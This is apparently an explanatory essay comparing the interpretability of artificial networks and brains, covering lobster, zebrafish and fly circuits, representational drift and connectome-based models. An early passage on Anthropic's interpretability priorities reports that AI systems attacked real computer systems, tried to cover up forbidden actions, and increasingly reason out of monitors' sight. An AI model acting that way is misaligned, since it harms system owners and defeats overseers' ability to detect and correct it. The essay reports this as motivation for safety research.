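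Some researchers object to this change of direction. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* grants that basic research is hard to defend when safety problems are pressing, because nobody can say in advance how it will be useful. But it calls the alternative, judging the work by chosen practical measures, "quietly broken".

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

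Lindsey explains that the need has become more urgent. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if another decade of work could produce a full explanation. The change at Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence for neural pessimism than the technical obstacles that Google DeepMind describes.

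## Is a brain easier or harder to understand than an artificial network?

A brain might be explainable even if nobody ever explains a large language model, because some of the many differences between brains and artificial networks might make brains easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording had no doubt that a trained image-recognition network is far easier to understand than a human brain, since researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment on it. But they acknowledged that brains might have helpful features, such as strong modularity, near-linearity or a lot of noise, and wanted researchers to be precise about which ones matter.

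### Access

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded Anthropic, says his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record how every unit responds to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same units later. He knows the weight of every connection, while a connectome may not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. He can also silence units, change single weights, or write part of a network by hand and insert it.

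Olah can also find out what makes a unit respond. A unit that is active for photographs of dogs might detect only ears or fur. To test this, he starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to excite the unit more. If a complete dog's head appears, the unit is detecting more than an ear.

Finally, researchers everywhere can study the same artificial network. Olah's colleagues all know that a particular unit in InceptionV1, an image network, detects cars. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting cell in a mouse soon loses access to it, and colleagues can't look for that cell in their own mice.

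One item on the list is a difference that better access to the brain wouldn't remove. Image networks usually apply the same weights at every position in a picture, so thousands of units are copies of one another. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough to study one at a time. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, and although many of them do similar jobs for different parts of the visual field, they aren't exact copies.

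The other advantages make networks easier to study without making them more intelligible. Suppose researchers could record only five of the clock-arithmetic network's 512 hidden units. They might never discover the circles, but the network would still be adding by the same short method.

Poor access to a brain can easily make it look inherently opaque. In the early 1980s, Eve Marder and Judith Eisen were working out how three types of neuron connect in a lobster. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder recalls realising "to our horror" that nine different circuits would fit all their recordings. They found the right one by using light to inactivate single neurons and pairs of neurons.

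### Chemicals that change a circuit

A trained network's weights stay fixed while people study it. A brain releases chemicals called neuromodulators that temporarily change how its cells and connections behave. These chemicals can make the same network of neurons produce entirely different outputs, according to *Dopamine maintains network synchrony via direct modulation of gap junctions*.

For example, a unit with weights of 0.5, −2 and 0.3 is off when all three inputs are 1, because the weighted total is −1.2. If a chemical weakens the middle connection to −0.5, the total rises to 0.3 and the unit turns on. Someone who had the wiring diagram but didn't know about the chemical would wrongly predict that the unit stays off.

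Hunger has this sort of effect in roundworms. Well-fed worms that are too warm move somewhere cooler, but starved worms do not. *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity* found that the temperature circuit still works in starved worms, but the activity of other types of cell masks it. The researchers restored the behaviour by inhibiting one of these types and activating another.

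Modulation therefore makes it harder to infer behaviour from a connectome alone. It is a smaller obstacle to understanding the brain, because one chemical can act on many cells at once, so an explanation may need only a few extra variables to account for it. Modulators may even make animals easier to compare. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* suggests that several modulators acting together at low levels make circuits in different individuals behave more alike.

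### Cells that change jobs

Brains also rewire themselves. *Rewiring the connectome* distinguishes changes in the number of synapses between connected cells from changes in which cells are connected. If two neurons share five synapses and lose one, the connection weakens but the wiring diagram stays the same. The diagram could therefore stay fairly stable despite rapid turnover of synapses, like the 7% a week that Hoel cites.

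Representational drift is more troubling. Over days or weeks, cells gradually change what they respond to, even though the animal performs a familiar task equally well. *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues, who spent a month tracking several hundred cells in the parietal cortex of mice that ran through a virtual maze. Each cell's relation to the maze was mostly stable within a day, but over weeks the cells reorganised so much that different ones carried the information.

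Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, tracked more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days. The patterns of activity at each point in a maze had an average correlation of 0.466 between neighbouring sessions and 0.117 between the sessions furthest apart. Changes in how the mice moved did not explain the drop, and the fitted curve showed no sign that any part of the code would stay the same forever.

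But the relationships between the patterns survived. The drift was consistent with a rotation of the whole code, which changes each cell's responses but keeps the patterns the same distance apart. Suppose two cells' activity, measured from their averages, is (5, 0) at the left end of a maze and (0, 5) at the right end. Weeks later it is (4, 3) at the left end and (−3, 4) at the right. The first cell's activity at the right end has fallen from its average to below it. Yet the distance between the two patterns is still √50, or about 7.1, so a map of the maze drawn from both cells has kept its shape.

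Researchers can also study the causes of drift. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, greatly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting cells that feed into it. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* traces some apparent drift to changes in how animals sample what they see. Cell type also matters. *Distinct roles of cortical layer 5 subtypes in associative learning* found that one type of cell in the mouse cortex kept its responses over five days of training while another type in the same layer reorganised.

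Drift supports the weak form of neural pessimism, since there is little point in assigning a cell a permanent role if its role changes within weeks. It gives less support to the stronger forms, because an account of the population could stay true while its cells change roles. That account would have to explain how the rest of the brain keeps reading a code that changes. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* proposes one explanation.

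### One rhythm, half a million circuits

The lobster circuit that Marder and Eisen studied produces the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the animal's stomach. Each cycle lasts about a second and a half, during which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker group fires first and silences the other two. When the inhibition ends, the LP cell rebounds with a burst, and the PY cells follow.

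Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a simulation to find out how precisely such a circuit has to be set. Their model had one cell for each group and seven synapses. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to very strong, and the other three could have any of six. The model also had five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their electrical properties. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6).

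About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, every feature was within the normal range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells and, for six of the seven synapses, every strength from zero to the maximum. Two circuits could have nearly identical rhythms even though each of the settings compared differed at least threefold between them.

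Biologists call it degeneracy when different arrangements of parts do the same job. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms if their cells had different electrical properties, so even a connectome that listed every synaptic strength would not be enough to predict what the circuit does.

Degeneracy makes it risky to average over animals. Suppose a circuit works when the product of two strengths is 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2, so both circuits work. Averaging them gives strengths of 4 and 4, whose product is 16, so the average animal's circuit would fail. Real lobsters and crabs do vary. In a talk at the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018), Marder reported that many important settings differ two- to sixfold between animals. All the animals cope well even with large changes in their surroundings, but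 extreme changes make their rhythms break down, which exposes the differences between them.

The rhythm can still be explained. In the working circuits, the pacemaker tends to inhibit LP through a fast synapse and PY through a slow one, so LP recovers sooner and fires first. The synapse from LP to PY has to be weak, and it exceeded a low value in only 0.1% of working circuits. Experimenters had already found both patterns in real animals. This explanation describes relations between settings and leaves many of the exact values open. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a method for mapping those relations more fully, by estimating which combinations of 31 settings are compatible with the rhythm.

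Artificial networks are degenerate too, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms show. But an interpretability researcher can choose one network and share exact copies of it, while a neuroscientist usually has to combine evidence from animals whose brains may solve the same problem differently.

### Why tidy cells can be cheaper

Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a few simple biological limits make single cells easier to interpret. Two of the most important are that firing rates can't be negative and that spikes use energy.

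Suppose two cells must carry two independent signals, each varying between −1 and 1. Each cell needs a resting rate high enough to keep its firing rate from going below zero. If each cell carries one signal, a resting rate of 1 is enough. The cells could instead carry the sum and the difference of the signals, divided by √2 to keep the overall variation the same. Those mixtures can fall to −1.41, so each cell needs a resting rate of 1.41. Carrying the same information in mixed form therefore takes 41% more spikes.

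This depends on the signals. If they are never extreme together, so that their sizes never add up to more than 1, the mixed cells need a resting rate of only 0.71 and mixing uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell use this kind of reasoning to explain why some cells specialise and others don't.

Energy can also affect which algorithm a network learns. In one of their examples, a network has to judge whether two inputs, each 1 or −1, match. A third input gives the answer away: it is Δ if they match and −Δ if they don't. The network can read the third input with two hidden units, or use four units that each recognise one combination of inputs. With the cost measured as the sum of the squared weights, the cheapest versions cost:

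reading the third input: 4/Δ

recognising combinations: 8/√(2 + Δ²)

If Δ is 0.5, reading the third input has a cost of 8 and recognising combinations has a cost of 5.3. If Δ is 1, the costs are 4 and 4.6, so reading the third input has the lower cost. An experimenter could tell which method a network used by checking whether a hidden unit responds to one combination or two.

Whittington and Dorrell conclude that the brain may be more interpretable than people often think, but they admit this is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. In vision, researchers often don't know the algorithm or even the exact task. Robinson's brainstem cells also fit the thesis poorly, because they have high resting rates and carry mixtures anyway.

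Distinct cell types also make a brain easier to understand. Under Dale's law, each neuron either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits them all, while a unit in an ordinary artificial network can excite some and inhibit others. Arnold and Robinson's integrator networks show why this might help. They all developed the same readable pattern of excitation and inhibition, but only when their connections had realistic constraints.

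### Costly wires and modules

Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a brain benefits from having cells that work together near each other. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), models with a fly's real wiring did slightly better on visual tasks than randomly wired models with similar amounts and lengths of wiring.

Researchers have also tried penalizing long connections in artificial networks. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) assigned each unit a position in space and penalized every connection in proportion to its length. On many simple tasks, the networks separated into visible modules. *Growing Brains* (2023) reports that recurrent networks trained this way on 20 cognitive tasks formed modules that were distinct in both position and function. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*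 (2025) extended the approach to networks that learn to make decisions from rewards, and added ways of finding the modules and identifying what they do.

However, modular wiring doesn't guarantee modular function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that a network can be fairly modular in structure with almost no division of labour. The parts specialised reliably only when very few connections joined them. An anatomist who sees two well-separated clumps of cells therefore can't assume that they do different jobs.

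Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) point out in *Topoformer* that neighbouring cells in the brain tend to respond to similar things, which makes the brain "more naïvely interpretable" than a network whose units are in no particular order. They gave a transformer language model a spatial layout by arranging units in its attention layers on grids and limiting some of the communication to nearby units. On a standard set of language tests, the model scored 75.3, compared with 76.9 for a similar model without the layout.

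The resulting maps had clear regions that responded more strongly to sentences about living or non-living things, and to concrete or abstract sentences. The maps for grammar were weak. Even the clear maps have limited value, because they show where in the model a distinction appears but not how the model uses it. *TopoNets* (Deb and Deb, 2025) produced brain-like maps in several vision and language models without much loss of performance, but good performance doesn't show that the models are easier to explain.

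The strongest evidence that a brain-like constraint makes networks easier to understand comes from the sparsely connected transformers. Their circuits were much smaller, but training them took a lot of compute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, leaves open whether sparsity or modularity can make models more transparent without greatly reducing their capabilities.

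### Noise and near-linearity

Noise might make a brain easier to understand by ruling out delicate solutions. With only one circle, the clock-arithmetic network's scores for the right answer and the next number would differ by 0.002, so random errors of 0.01 would often make it choose wrongly. A noisy brain can't depend on such small differences, so its important signals should be large or repeated in many cells, which makes them easier to find. But repetition also makes lesions harder to interpret. Lillicrap and Kording suggested only that noise might help, and the case for it still rests mostly on argument.

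Near-linearity makes a system easier to understand, as it does in the eye-movement system Robinson studied, but the whole brain can't be nearly linear. Any series of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step, just as doubling and then tripling is the same as multiplying by six. No single linear step can detect whether two inputs match, so a brain that recognises faces must be strongly nonlinear somewhere.

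### What animals inherit

Two training runs can produce networks that use different units for the same function, so researchers have to start again with each new network. Animals of one species develop from similar genomes, which are too small to specify every connection but can specify cell types and the general layout. For example, every lobster has an LP cell that experimenters can find. This gives them part of the advantage Olah gets from identical copies of a network, although the cell's exact settings vary between animals.

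Mammals have far too many neurons for anyone to match them one by one, but their brain regions are fairly consistent. The forum post *the case for radical optimism about interpretability* notes that knowing roughly what a region does narrows down what its cells might be computing. It also notes that a biological neuron is a more sophisticated computer than an artificial unit, which makes the brain harder to understand.

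Inherited structure helps us most in understanding circuits that need little learning, such as those for reflexes and rhythms. It helps much less with the arbitrary facts an individual has learned, which were Lillicrap and Kording's main worry.

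## Which biological circuits have been explained neuron by neuron?

Nobody has explained every neuron in a large circuit, but researchers can now explain what many cell types do in a few fish and fly circuits. These circuits do simple jobs, such as holding an eye still or keeping track of which way the animal is facing.

Most of this work starts from a connectome. Neuroscientists long disagreed about how useful connectomes would be. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate in which Sebastian Seung argued that they could reveal the brain's computations. Anthony Movshon replied that someone who knew every connection still wouldn't understand how the brain produces thought and behaviour.

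### The integrator's wiring

The neural integrator is a circuit that turns brief eye-velocity commands into a lasting signal of eye position. Robinson thought no available technology could test how its cells work together. In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior from a synaptic wiring diagram*, Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) mapped much of the circuit in a six-day-old zebrafish.

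They used an electron microscope to image a block a quarter of a millimetre long from one side of the fish's brainstem. Software traced the neurons through the images, and skilled players of the online game Eyewire corrected its mistakes. The map contains 2,884 neurons, some of them only partly inside the block, and 75,163 synapses.

Of these neurons, 540 form a core whose members feed signals back to one another. A program that looks for tightly connected groups divided the core into two modules, although earlier anatomists had called this part of the brain "diffuse" and cells with different jobs are mixed together there. Two cells in the same module shared about six times as many synapses, on average, as two cells in different modules. One module connects mainly to cells that control the body, and the other to cells that control the eyes.

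The eye module has two halves, one for each eye. Each half contains three groups of cells connected in a loop, with each group exciting the next. Theorists had long expected the integrator to depend on positive feedback, and these loops can provide it.

Vishwanathan and colleagues then built a model directly from the map. They made every cell respond linearly to its inputs and set the strength of the connection from cell j to cell i as follows:

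strength = ± β × (synapses from j to i) ÷ (all synapses onto i)

If a cell receives 200 synapses and 10 come from one neighbour, that connection has a strength of 0.05β, where β is a scale factor shared by every connection. The sign is based on earlier evidence about which cells excite and which inhibit. The researchers chose β so that activity would persist after a command ended.

The model predicted that cells receiving signals from the inner ear would hardly change their firing with eye position, that integrator cells would vary widely in how strongly they responded to it, and that the cells driving the eye muscles would respond most. Recordings from other fish showed much the same pattern. The researchers had adjusted the overall scale of the predictions to match the recordings, but not the differences between cell types. The predictions were much worse when the researchers replaced the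 real synapses with places where two cells came close enough to connect.

The model fitted best if a cell on its own lost most of its response in about one second, rather than the 5 milliseconds that Arnold and Robinson had assumed. By the earlier feedback formula, a 20-second memory then needs feedback of 0.95 instead of 0.99975, so the feedback can be set much less precisely.

The map also suggests how the same circuit could move the eyes together or separately. As a made-up example, suppose each half feeds 0.9 of its activity back to itself and receives 0.05 of the other half's. If both halves are equally active, the feedback is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the signal lasts about 20 seconds. If one half is above its resting level and the other equally far below, the feedback is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the signal lasts about 7 seconds. The real wiring also has two such patterns. Vishwanathan and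 colleagues think the one with stronger feedback keeps the eyes moving together and the one with weaker feedback allows them to differ.

This is the kind of explanation Robinson thought was out of reach, although it mostly explains groups of cells. When the researchers shuffled the connections within and between the two halves, without mixing up the halves, the model still matched the recordings reasonably well. It failed when they shuffled connections across the whole eye module. So the behaviour they tested depends on how the groups connect but not much on which particular cells do. It also doesn't depend on the three-group loops, whose purpose is still uncertain.

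The fish integrator also differs from Arnold and Robinson's trained networks, which relied on inhibition between the two sides of the brain. The fish model includes only one side, because earlier experiments had indicated that each side can hold eye position on its own. Feedback is important in both, but the trained networks' arrangement of it is not the only one that could evolve.

The model also treats all synapses as equally strong and ignores neuromodulators. Because the recordings came from different fish, the researchers could compare only populations of cells, so nobody has checked the model's prediction for any one of the 2,884 neurons. The model covers only eye movements made while the body is still.

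### Wiring plus a task

Predictions about particular cells are easier to check in flies. The fly's optic lobe, which processes vision, repeats nearly the same small circuit for each facet of the eye. Researchers can recognise the same cell types in every fly and have recorded from many of them.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 of these types. Their network had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in 721 repeating columns. The connectome determined which cells connected and with how many synapses. It couldn't show how strong a single synapse is, how quickly each cell responds, or how active each cell is at rest. The researchers assumed that these properties are the same for all cells of a type, or for all connections between the same two types, which left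 only 734 unknown numbers.

They found values for these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. They repeated the training to get 50 models, then compared the models' activity with results from 26 published studies.

Some cells in the optic lobe respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters knew. The model that did best on the motion task got 30 right. The models also identified the two best-known types of motion-detecting cell, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones.

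The network's wiring shows how a T4 cell can tell up from down. A cell that prefers upward motion gets fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from just above. Suppose an edge takes 50 milliseconds to travel between these two places, and inhibition takes 50 milliseconds longer than excitation to reach the cell. An upward-moving edge reaches the middle first, so the cell responds 100 milliseconds before the inhibition arrives. A downward-moving edge triggers the inhibition 50 milliseconds before the excitation, so the two signals arrive together and cancel out.

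In the trained models, most of the difference between the two directions comes from the timing of inhibition from a cell type called Mi4. This matches voltage measurements from real T4 cells. But researchers haven't settled how even this much-studied circuit works. A referee's report in the published *Peer Review File* notes that three research groups had reached three different conclusions about whether real T4 and T5 cells boost motion in one direction, suppress it in the other, do both or do neither.

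Lappalainen and colleagues also tested whether their models needed both the wiring and the training. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers correctly predicted most preferences for light or dark, but predicted responses to motion poorly. Models trained without detailed wiring also made poor predictions.

Even with both, the models did not all work the same way. The T4 cells that prefer upward motion in real flies preferred upward motion in some models, downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The models with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the motion task, 5.297, but the error of those with the opposite preference was less than half a per cent higher, at 5.316. In the models with the opposite preference, Mi4 and another cell type had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Measuring either cell type in a fly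 would show which group of models to discard.

One referee argued that this was a potentially serious limitation, because researchers studying a less familiar circuit might not have a recording to help them choose. That is a fair objection to the idea that wiring and a task are enough. It matters less if the method is used to find good experiments, since the models can be used to identify which measurement would settle the question. They also make predictions that nobody had tested, such as that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion independently of T4 and T5. However, the best group of models got one well-known cell type, Tm4, backwards.

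The method may work better in brains than in ordinary artificial networks because most neurons connect to few others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with networks that read handwritten digits. They copied the wiring of a trained network, but not its connection strengths, and trained the copy on the same task. When the network had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between a cell's responses in the original and its counterpart's in the copy was 0.85. With 80%, it was 0.38. A referee pointed out that in densely connected networks nothing identifies which cell in the copy corresponds to which in the original, so the low figure may exaggerate how differently the two networks work.

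### Predictions that came before the recordings

Physiologists knew what T4 and T5 cells do before anyone built the model. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) attempted the harder task of predicting the function of cells that nobody had recorded from. The optic lobe has more than 200 cell types of its own, and physiologists had recorded visual responses from fewer than 20% of them.

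Seung started with three types of neuron called Dm3. Their main input comes from Tm1 cells, each of which responds to darkening at roughly one point in the visual field. For each of 1,273 Dm3 cells, he traced the Tm1 cells that connect to it and marked their positions on a map of the eye. Each Dm3 cell's inputs formed a narrow strip, typically about four times as long as it was wide. The strips ran in a different direction for each Dm3 type.

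If a Dm3 cell adds up inputs from three points in a row, a dark bar lying along the row activates all three inputs, while a bar lying across it activates only one. Seung therefore predicted that each type of Dm3 cell responds best to bars at a particular angle. He made similar predictions for three types of TmY cell, which receive inhibition from Dm3 cells that respond best to roughly the opposite angle. He suggested that this inhibition makes the TmY cells more selective for angle.

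Recordings now support part of this account. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) measured the visual responses of 43 cell types and found that connectomes accurately predict preferences for angle. *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, simulated Seung's circuit and found that the simulated cells had very similar preferences to the real Dm3 cells that Heng Wu recorded. In the simulation, these preferences depended on inhibition as well as the shape of the inputs. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* used the complete fly connectome and more realistic, spiking neurons, and also found cells organised by the angles they prefer.

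Wiring was less informative about other cells. Seung found that LC10e cells receive input from two TmY types that prefer different angles. An LC10e cell would respond to lines at either angle if one input is enough to activate it, but it might detect corners if it needs both. If each input counts as 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives the first result and 1.5 gives the second. The connectome doesn't show the threshold, so Seung could only guess which is right.

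Currier and Clandinin also found that wiring predicts some properties badly, including how large an area of the visual field a cell responds to. Currier's conference abstract about the same project, *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics in the fly visual system* (2025), reported that cells with similar wiring did not necessarily have similar responses. Adding up a cell's inputs, each weighted by its number of synapses, predicted the cell's activity poorly, because the strongest inputs had more influence than their share of synapses would suggest. This is a reason for caution about the fish model, which adds up inputs the same way.

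Clandinin told The Transmitter that such models may give a "sketch" of what an area does but are unreliable about the details. Seung's results with Dm3 show that a sketch can still be very useful, because they gave physiologists a specific and correct idea of what to look for in cells whose function had been unknown since their discovery in 1970.

### A compass in the fly's brain

The fly's sense of direction is probably the best example of a circuit that people understand through the roles of its cells. A ring of neurons in the middle of the brain, often called compass cells, tracks which way the fly is facing. At any moment, neighbouring cells in one part of the ring are active while the rest are mostly quiet. This bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns.

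Theorists had proposed a similar arrangement, called a ring attractor, decades before anyone found one in a fly. Cells that stand for similar directions excite one another and inhibit cells that stand for different directions. The excitation keeps the bump going, and the inhibition stops it from spreading. Since no point on the ring is special, the bump can rest anywhere on it.

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, worked out how the bump moves in the dark, when the fly can't see landmarks. Two groups of shift cells receive a copy of the bump and send it back to the compass cells, one group slightly clockwise of where it came from and the other slightly counterclockwise. When the fly turns, one group becomes more active and pulls the bump towards its side.

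The table shows a simplified version with made-up numbers. When the fly is still, each group returns a half-strength copy of the bump, and the two groups shift their copies one place in opposite directions. When the fly turns, only one group is active, and it returns a full-strength copy.

| Place on the ring | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump at the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
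| Total when the fly is still | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total when the fly turns | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The bump stays centred on place 3 when the fly is still but moves halfway to place 4 when the fly turns. Inhibition then reduces the totals so that the activity doesn't keep growing.

Turner-Evans and colleagues tested this account in flies walking on a floating ball. The difference in activity between the two groups of shift cells followed the fly's turning speed, with an average correlation of 0.65 across ten flies. In electrical recordings, 12 individual shift cells fired an average of 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way. The researchers also blocked the shift cells' output and found that the compass cells' activity depends on it.

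In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, later researchers briefly stimulated shift cells in flies that were walking steadily in one direction, which made the bump jump to another part of the ring. Soon afterwards, the flies usually turned in the direction that would bring the bump back, and in 40% of trials it returned to where it had started. This is strong evidence that the fly uses the bump to steer, because the flies were correcting for a change in heading that had not happened.

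The real ring has far fewer cells than theorists thought it needed. With so few, the bump of activity should slide towards favoured positions whenever the fly stops. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues found that it often doesn't (*Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*, 2024). In some flies walking in the dark, the bump followed turns accurately and stayed in place for several seconds while the fly stood still.

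They then showed mathematically that even six cells can hold a bump steady at any angle, but only if the excitation between them has one of a few exact strengths. In their model these were 12, 4 and 2.4. With a strength of 6 or 3, the bump drifted to favoured positions. Such small networks are sensitive to noise and to slight errors in their settings, so the explanation leaves open how a fly's brain gets its settings right and keeps them that way.

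A fly also has to learn how the landmarks around it relate to positions on the compass ring. The Transmitter's *Completely new learning mechanism drives navigation in fruit flies* describes research by Mark Plitt and his colleagues into how this happens. The synapses involved are inhibitory, so a connection has to weaken, rather than strengthen, when the cells on both sides are active together. Suppose a cell that responds to a tree inhibits the whole ring. When the fly faces the tree, that cell's connections to the active compass cells weaken. When the fly sees the tree there again, those cells receive the least inhibition and the bump moves back to them.

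The fly's visual experience determines the strengths of these connections, but the explanation of how they work would be the same for any landmark. The compass is therefore a small biological example of a memory that people can explain without listing its contents, though it only has to recover an angle.

### Maps of whole brains

In 2023, researchers finished the first connectome of an adult female fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* added the right optic lobe of a male fly, with about 53,000 neurons sorted into types. Other teams have mapped the nerve cord, which connects the brain to the legs and wings. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in *Nature Methods*, concludes that researchers can already use these maps to predict function from structure.

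Researchers can use the maps in simulations to find cells that matter for a behaviour. The Transmitter describes a model of the fly's response to taste in which sugar activated neurons known to help extend the mouthparts. Living flies stopped extending their mouthparts when researchers silenced the neurons that the simulation had identified. This confirms that the cells are necessary for the behaviour, but not that the simulation has every step between them right.

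The maps can also help explain previously unknown cells. *Connectomes*, a review, describes a visual cell type called LT52 that researchers first identified in the whole-brain map. They combined this map with maps of the nerve cord and traced a short path from sensors in the front legs to LT52. Its outputs suggested that it could inhibit cells that steer the fly towards moving objects. Recordings showed that LT52 responds more reliably to the fly's own movements than to things it sees. The researchers concluded that LT52 stops a grooming fly from turning towards its own legs.

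A whole brain would be much easier to explain if people could study it one small circuit at a time. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* offers some reason to think they can. In a simplified model of the whole fly brain, activity was best described in terms of small sets of neurons, and each set had little effect on the others. But in other analyses of the connectome, short paths connect almost any two neurons, which could let signals spread widely. Experimenters would have to stimulate the sets in living flies to find out how independent they are.

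All these simulations have gaps. Eve Marder, whose work on lobsters showed how misleading a wiring diagram can be, told The Transmitter that fly connectomes don't show electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells, so signals may take routes that no simulation includes. A connectome also shows an animal's wiring at only one moment, so it can't show how the connections change with experience. Benjamin Cowley, who models the fly's visual system, added that a model copying one fly's wiring exactly may miss principles that apply to all flies.

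By Gao and Ganguli's standard, even a perfect simulation of the fly's brain would not be enough to understand it. The work on the fly's compass is a success because researchers know which cells are involved and can explain the mechanism in a few sentences.

### How much these circuits tell us about larger brains

These circuits show that Robinson was wrong to think it futile in general to explain brains through their cells. Researchers can describe the roles of shift cells and T4 cells, and they have tested some of those roles by changing the cells' activity. But the explanations usually apply to types of cell, or in the fish integrator to even larger groups, and rarely to individual neurons.

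These circuits are also unusually easy to explain. The integrator holds an eye position and the compass holds an angle, so researchers knew what to look for in the activity. The fly's optic lobe repeats its wiring hundreds of times, which is why Lappalainen and colleagues could describe 1.5 million connections with a wiring pattern and 734 adjustable numbers. Genes determine much of the layout, so results from one animal apply to others. A pessimist could say that these circuits, like networks that do clock arithmetic, have short explanations because they have simple jobs.

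That reply is strongest for the parts of the cortex that store what a person has learned. These parts may have no repeating columns with the same wiring in every individual, and their connections may reflect millions of unrelated facts. The best maps of mammalian cortex are still far from explaining such regions. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* combines the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain with recordings of its neurons. One of the main findings is that cells with similar responses tend to connect to each other, across layers and areas. This rule is useful, but it doesn't explain how a mouse recognises something it has seen before.

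## Do opaque network models add to our understanding of the brain?

Wiring maps have so far explained little of the mammalian cortex, so many neuroscientists instead train artificial networks to predict how its cells will respond. They then use the networks as models of those cells. These networks are often more accurate than any model a person could write by hand, but they are also opaque. Critics say that neuroscientists who use them have only replaced one black box with another.

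### Is a network a theory?

Psychologists had a similar argument about connectionist models of the mind. In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued against treating these networks as theories, or even as simulations of theories, though they may help people develop theories. Suppose a programmer thinks readers look up each word in a mental list, and writes a program that does this. If the program makes the same mistakes as people, that is evidence for the idea. A network that learns to read from examples has no such idea written into it. Its success shows that some set of weights can perform the task, but not which properties of the weights matter or whether people share them.

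Another critic, Green, treated every unit and connection as a theoretical entity. On that view, a network is a theory with hundreds or thousands of parts, most of which don't correspond to anything in particular in the mind. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that theories come from scientists, not from models. A modeller experiments on a network, works out which of its general properties produce the behaviour, and sets out a theory based on them in an article.

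His best example concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make both errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog", and visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot". Damaged networks made both kinds of error. David Plaut and Tim Shallice varied the networks' layout, training and method of testing, and found that these hardly affected the pattern of errors. The errors arose because each word's meaning had become a stable pattern of activity that attracted similar patterns, like the stable points in the three-bit memory networks. Damage can shift the boundaries between these patterns, so that the network settles on the wrong meaning for a word.

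This is a good reply, but it implies that much of McCloskey's point is correct. Plaut and Shallice had a theory because they had found out what mattered in their networks, and the networks alone would not have given them one. Green was also complaining about networks with at most a few thousand connections, and finding out what matters is much harder in networks with millions.

Doerig and colleagues defend today's larger models by calling networks a language for expressing theories of the brain. For example, a neuroscientist who suspects that feedback between brain areas helps vision can train networks with and without feedback and compare both with brain recordings. Doerig and colleagues argue that simple models can't replace these networks, because a model that works on raw images in natural conditions needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. They also apply a standard from the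 philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has core assumptions its members don't test directly, and that people should judge the programme by whether it keeps producing new predictions that turn out to be right.

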